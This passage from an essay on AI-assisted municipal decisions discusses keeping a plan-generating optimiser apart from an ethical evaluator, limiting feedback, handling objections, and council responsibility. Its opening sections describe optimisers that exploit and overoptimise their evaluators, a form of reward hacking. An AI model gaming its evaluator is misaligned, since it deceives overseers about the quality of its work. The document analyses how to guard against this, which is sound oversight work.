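Retraining the evaluator on fresh judgements allows more optimisation before the true score declines. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds β × d × ln k to the final true score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Retraining does not remove ordinary selection bias.

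Occasional trusted checks may come too late if the optimiser learns quickly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, using a perfect checker at every tenth training step was enough when a flaw only stalled progress. To prevent a complete collapse, the researchers had to use it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### What feedback is worth

Withholding feedback deprives an honest team of criticism it could use to improve a plan. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how often a language model's answers met their requirements as the model revised them in response to a judge. When the judge had the information it needed, the pass rate rose by 4.8 percentage points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. When the judge lacked that information, the pass rate fell from 85 to 73 per cent in the first round and to 68 by the third.

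Even informed feedback did not always help. A version that consulted the informed judge once per answer, instead of three times, reached 87.4 per cent, while a control group that received no report from the judge reached 89.9 per cent.

These results favour a few well-informed revisions. Two rounds brought nearly all of the benefit in that study. In the city's example, a bad plan has a 14 per cent chance of passing within three attempts (the original and two revisions), compared with 64 per cent within 20. If a held-out evaluator with unrelated errors then passes 5 per cent of the bad plans that got through in three attempts, the chance falls from 14 to 0.7 per cent.

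The amount of detail in the evaluator's feedback can also vary with the type of criterion. If a plan overloads a power line, the evaluator can report which line and by how much, because correcting an exactly measured fault makes the plan better. For a criterion that depends on judgement, such as whether the plan shares disruption fairly, it can name the criterion and the district affected but withhold the score and its reasoning. This shows the team where to improve the plan while giving them little help in making it more persuasive.

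## Putting the options and the verdicts before the person who decides

The city may limit what the evaluator tells the optimiser, but the council needs to see everything, especially when the evaluator and optimiser disagree. Suppose the optimiser recommends plan A, the cheapest at $10 million. The evaluator objects that only one of the six cooling centres would have backup power, but the council's criterion requires four. Plan C meets the criterion for $500,000 more. Before it sees the plans, the council should decide what effect an objection will have, as it does with the criteria.

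### Four ways to handle an objection

A *binding veto* stops the plan, as GRACE's guard stops an action outside the permitted kinds. A *penalty* lowers the plan's score, and whether the plan is chosen then depends on its rank. *Return for revision* sends the plan back to the optimiser, within the limit on attempts. *Referral* puts the plan and the objection before the council.

A penalty can hide the decision. Suppose the city adds $100,000 to a plan's cost for each cooling centre short of four. Plan A then counts as $10.3 million and still beats plan C at $10.5 million. At $200,000 per centre, plan A counts as $10.6 million and plan C wins. A council that saw only the ranking would not know that the penalty rate had determined the winner. A penalty is reasonable when the council is willing to trade the value against cost and has approved the rate.

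A veto suits a limit that the council will not trade for other benefits, provided the evaluator can measure breaches accurately. The council remains in charge if it wrote the rule and can openly repeal it for all plans at once.

The city can change a battery's software settings after approving a plan, but it cannot reverse a death in a heatwave. Blocking a plan can also do permanent harm, for instance if a grant expires while engineers investigate. The table is based on the assumption that a delay does less damage than a wrongful approval.

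| What the objection concerns | The city could undo the harm | The city could not undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit that the evaluator can measure exactly | Return for revision | Veto |
| A value the council would trade at an approved rate | Penalty, shown separately from the cost | Referral |
| A disputed value, or a breach the evaluator is unsure of | Referral, perhaps with a small trial | Referral, with the plan on hold |

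Plan A belongs in the last cell if the evaluator does not know whether some cooling centres already have generators of their own.

Another advantage of referral is its openness. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a self-described tentative research note, proposes that an AI adviser raise an ethical concern explicitly, say when it falls outside the question asked, and leave the decision to the user. For unusually consequential decisions, it proposes that the adviser also ask whether the person should consult others or gather more information first. An evaluator could do the same by recommending a site visit before the vote.

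### When one flag in three is right

The weight given to an objection should depend on how often such objections are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 options violate a criterion, and the evaluator flags 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. It then flags 90 options that violate the criterion and 180 that are acceptable, so only one in three of the 270 flagged options is a violation. Of the 730 options it passes, 10 are violations, or about 1.4 per cent.

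If the city had to act on the flag alone, it should block the option when a wrongful approval would be more than twice as bad as a wrongful rejection, because wrongful rejections would be twice as common. An inquiry is better when there is time for it and it would be less bad than either mistake. The table applies this to two cases, using invented figures for how bad each outcome is, averaged over many flagged options, and assumes that an inquiry always finds the right answer.

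| Flagged option | Approve anyway | Block | Inquire first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge a battery now (wrongful approval costs $60,000, wrongful block $300) | $20,000 | $200 | No time |
| Adopt plan A (wrongful approval costs $3 million, wrongful block $500,000) | $1 million | $333,000 | $20,000 |

The city should therefore block the discharge automatically and investigate plan A. A council that refuses to put a price on harm can still ask whether one mistake is more than twice as bad as the other.

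A second evaluator could carry out part of the inquiry. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 69 per cent of the options that both flag are real violations, compared with 6 per cent of those that only the first flags. If the two tend to make the same errors, the second verdict adds little.

How often a flag is right also depends on how common violations are among the options. If only 1 per cent of the options were violations, about 4 per cent of flags would be right, and if half were, 82 per cent would be. Planted faults cannot show how common violations are, so that figure has to come from a sample of real plans. Both flags and passes are less reliable when the evaluator is not independent of the optimiser. If the evaluator catches only 60 per cent of the violations among the plans the optimiser recommends, one flag in four is right, and the share of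 violations among the plans it passes rises from 1.4 to 5.3 per cent.

People find detection rates hard to use. Kennedy lists the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to focus on a specific example and neglect background information, among the biases that can lead people to act against their values. The evaluator should therefore report that "about one in three objections like this has proved correct", and not just give a "90 per cent detection rate".

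### What people do with a second opinion

No experiment appears to have tested how a council uses a separate ethical evaluator. In the closest studies, people receive a recommendation from an AI system and a second opinion. *Over-reliance* means following the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw the answers of an AI model that was right on 15 reviews, and some also saw another person's judgement. When these second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance on the AI fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Both changes were larger when the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy did not change significantly,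 because the smaller rise in under-reliance affected the 15 reviews the AI got right, while the fall in over-reliance affected only the 5 it got wrong.

In single reviews, a disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI whether or not the AI was right, even though the disagreements were some evidence of error. The people who usually agreed with the AI disputed 18 per cent of its correct answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. About 43 per cent of their disagreements therefore pointed to a real error, which is not far from the council's one in three.

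The balance would be worse with a more accurate optimiser. If the same shifts occurred over 100 recommendations, 90 of them sound, people would avoid about one bad plan and reject five or six good ones. That might be acceptable if the bad plan would cause deaths, but not if it would cause a few months of roadworks.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues attributed the same second opinions either to a person or to another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference, and in two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was lower than without them. In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants saw second opinions only if they asked, and just over a third of them ever did. Among 31 people who asked for opinions that usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for similar people who could not ask,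 and under-reliance did not rise significantly. This is promising, but the comparison was exploratory and covered a small group that chose to ask. Since most people never asked, the system should show a serious objection without waiting for a request.

#### Agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system. Half of them also saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

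Participants treated agreement between the assessments as confirmation that the advice was correct, although it gave no information about whether it was. Seeing the assessments agree made them more likely to follow correct advice (80.0 per cent, up from 70.8) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share its errors. A council told that the optimiser and the evaluator agree may also mistake agreement for confirmation.

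Seeing a disagreement changed almost nothing, which seems to conflict with the film-review results, but the two studies displayed disagreement differently. With two assessments and a yes-or-no answer, one assessment always supports the final advice, whereas a disagreeing second opinion in the film study opposed the AI. Mishra and colleagues also point out that their screen did not explain what a disagreement meant. They suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. That would not be enough for the city, because the council would soon learn to treat the absence of separate assessments as approval.

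In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. The 260 people in this part of the study predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcomes of speed dates. Three advisers led to better decisions than one on incomes and dating, but five were not significantly better than one on any task.

People found unanimous advice hard to resist. On the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers wrongly disagreed with them, compared with 60 per cent when one adviser dissented. But dissent also made people less willing to accept correct advice. They switched to the panel's correct answer 90 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46 per cent when it was split. When five advisers split three to two, people became less confident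 on two of the three tasks and no more accurate on any. The council should therefore read the reason for a dissent as well as the vote count.

Showing both sides of the argument may help when the system is wrong, which is when help matters most. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. The half who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate where the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An inquiry into an objection should therefore go to a specific source, such as the health department, rather than be a general search for reassurance.

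### The decision record

The council needs a record that separates what the city measured from what somebody judged. Here is an invented example for plan A:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Options | A, B, C and "build nothing", each with the case for and against |
| Measured outcomes of plan A | $10.0 million; 30% of under-served load served; 1 of 6 cooling centres with backup power |
| Criterion breached | At least 4 cooling centres must have backup power |
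| Evaluator's uncertainty | About one in three objections like this has proved correct; the list of centres does not record private generators |
| Known dependence | The evaluator uses a different model and its own list of centres, but the same grid map and census as the optimiser |
| Discarded alternatives | A $12 million plan serving 60% of the under-served load, removed by the cost limit; home insulation, removed because the grid model cannot simulate it |
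| Question to settle | Do any of the other five centres have generators? |
| Decision | The council's choice, its reasons and the names of those who voted for it |

The question matters because it lets the council check the objection. In Kennedy's design, a critique can include questions for the user to investigate, such as whether a product contains disposable plastic. Kennedy also notes that an argument for or against an option may concern facts or values. Here, an engineer can establish the number of generators in an afternoon, but the council has to decide whether four protected centres are enough.

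A verdict that finds no breach should also list what was not assessed. "No breach found on three criteria; effects on frail residents not assessed" is better than "passed ethical review".

Council members should write down a provisional choice after reading the options and outcomes but before seeing the recommendation and the verdicts. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that this helps measure reliance, because nobody can tell whether advice influenced a person whose first choice already matched it. Over a few years, the provisional choices would show whether members change their minds more often when the evaluator is right than when it is wrong.

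### Who answers for the choice

Dividing the work between two components may leave nobody responsible for the result. The optimiser's team can say the evaluator passed the plan, the evaluator's team can say it only applied the criteria, and the council can say it followed expert advice. The council may also treat an ethical pass as permission and stop thinking about the plan.

Experiments on moral advice give some support to the second worry. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. When ChatGPT advised pushing and gave reasons, 70 per cent said it was right, compared with 27 per cent when it advised against. Without reasons, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the figures with reasons. The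 researchers conclude that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people were given answers that went against accepted moral norms, and an AI that explained its choices swayed them about as much as a human majority did. A council has more time and more at stake than these participants, but its members also face choices they would be glad to avoid.

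Advice also affects how others judge the person who decides. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people could pay to punish decision-makers who had acted selfishly. They punished less when the advice had encouraged selfishness, and more when it had encouraged generosity, than when there had been no advice. It made no difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. If voters react similarly, a pass will protect the council from blame, and overriding an objection will be politically risky even when the objection is wrong. Referral could then work like a veto, which is another reason to publish how often objections prove correct.

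Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describe responsibility as answering for a decision by justifying it, changing it or bearing its consequences. An algorithm cannot take on this responsibility because it has no agency of its own. The council remains responsible for its decision even when the evaluator has passed the option it chooses.

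Nor does a second component create the problem. Decision support already divides responsibility between the analysts who design the method and the people who use it. Analysts set general rules in advance, while decision-makers know the exceptions from experience. In the example Bellenguez and colleagues use, software that minimises driving time may exhaust a driver, whereas a manager who plans routes by hand tends to leave some slack. Some cases fall between the two, because each side believes they belong to the other. Adding an evaluator creates another boundary where this can happen, so the city has to assign the work explicitly:

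- The optimiser's team answers for the grid model, the search and the reported costs.
- The evaluator's team answers for applying the criteria correctly and for reporting what it could not judge.
- The council answers for the criteria, the choice and anything that nobody else has been assigned.

When these duties are written down, separating optimisation from evaluation can make responsibility clearer than a single combined score does. If a cooling centre loses power, the record shows whether the forecast was wrong, the evaluator missed the breach or the council accepted the risk. Approval can still become a formality, so the audit office should review a sample of the council's approvals as well as its overrides.

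Some disagreements should not go to either technical team. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that using a technical solution to settle a political controversy conceals the dispute and gives analysts a political role they have no mandate for. If the eastern and western districts both want the last battery, engineers who chose a veto or a penalty rate would be settling a political dispute by technical means.

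The reply is weaker against the gradual loss of judgement. Bellenguez and colleagues warn of *ethical deskilling*, in which people who meet a problem mainly through software lose practice in noticing what the software leaves out, and newcomers may never acquire the skill. Keeping a person in the loop does not prevent this if the software has already framed the choice. Council members could visit the districts concerned and judge a few plans each year without seeing scores or verdicts. They would also need the power to ask for an option outside the shortlist, even though this uses some of the time the software saves.
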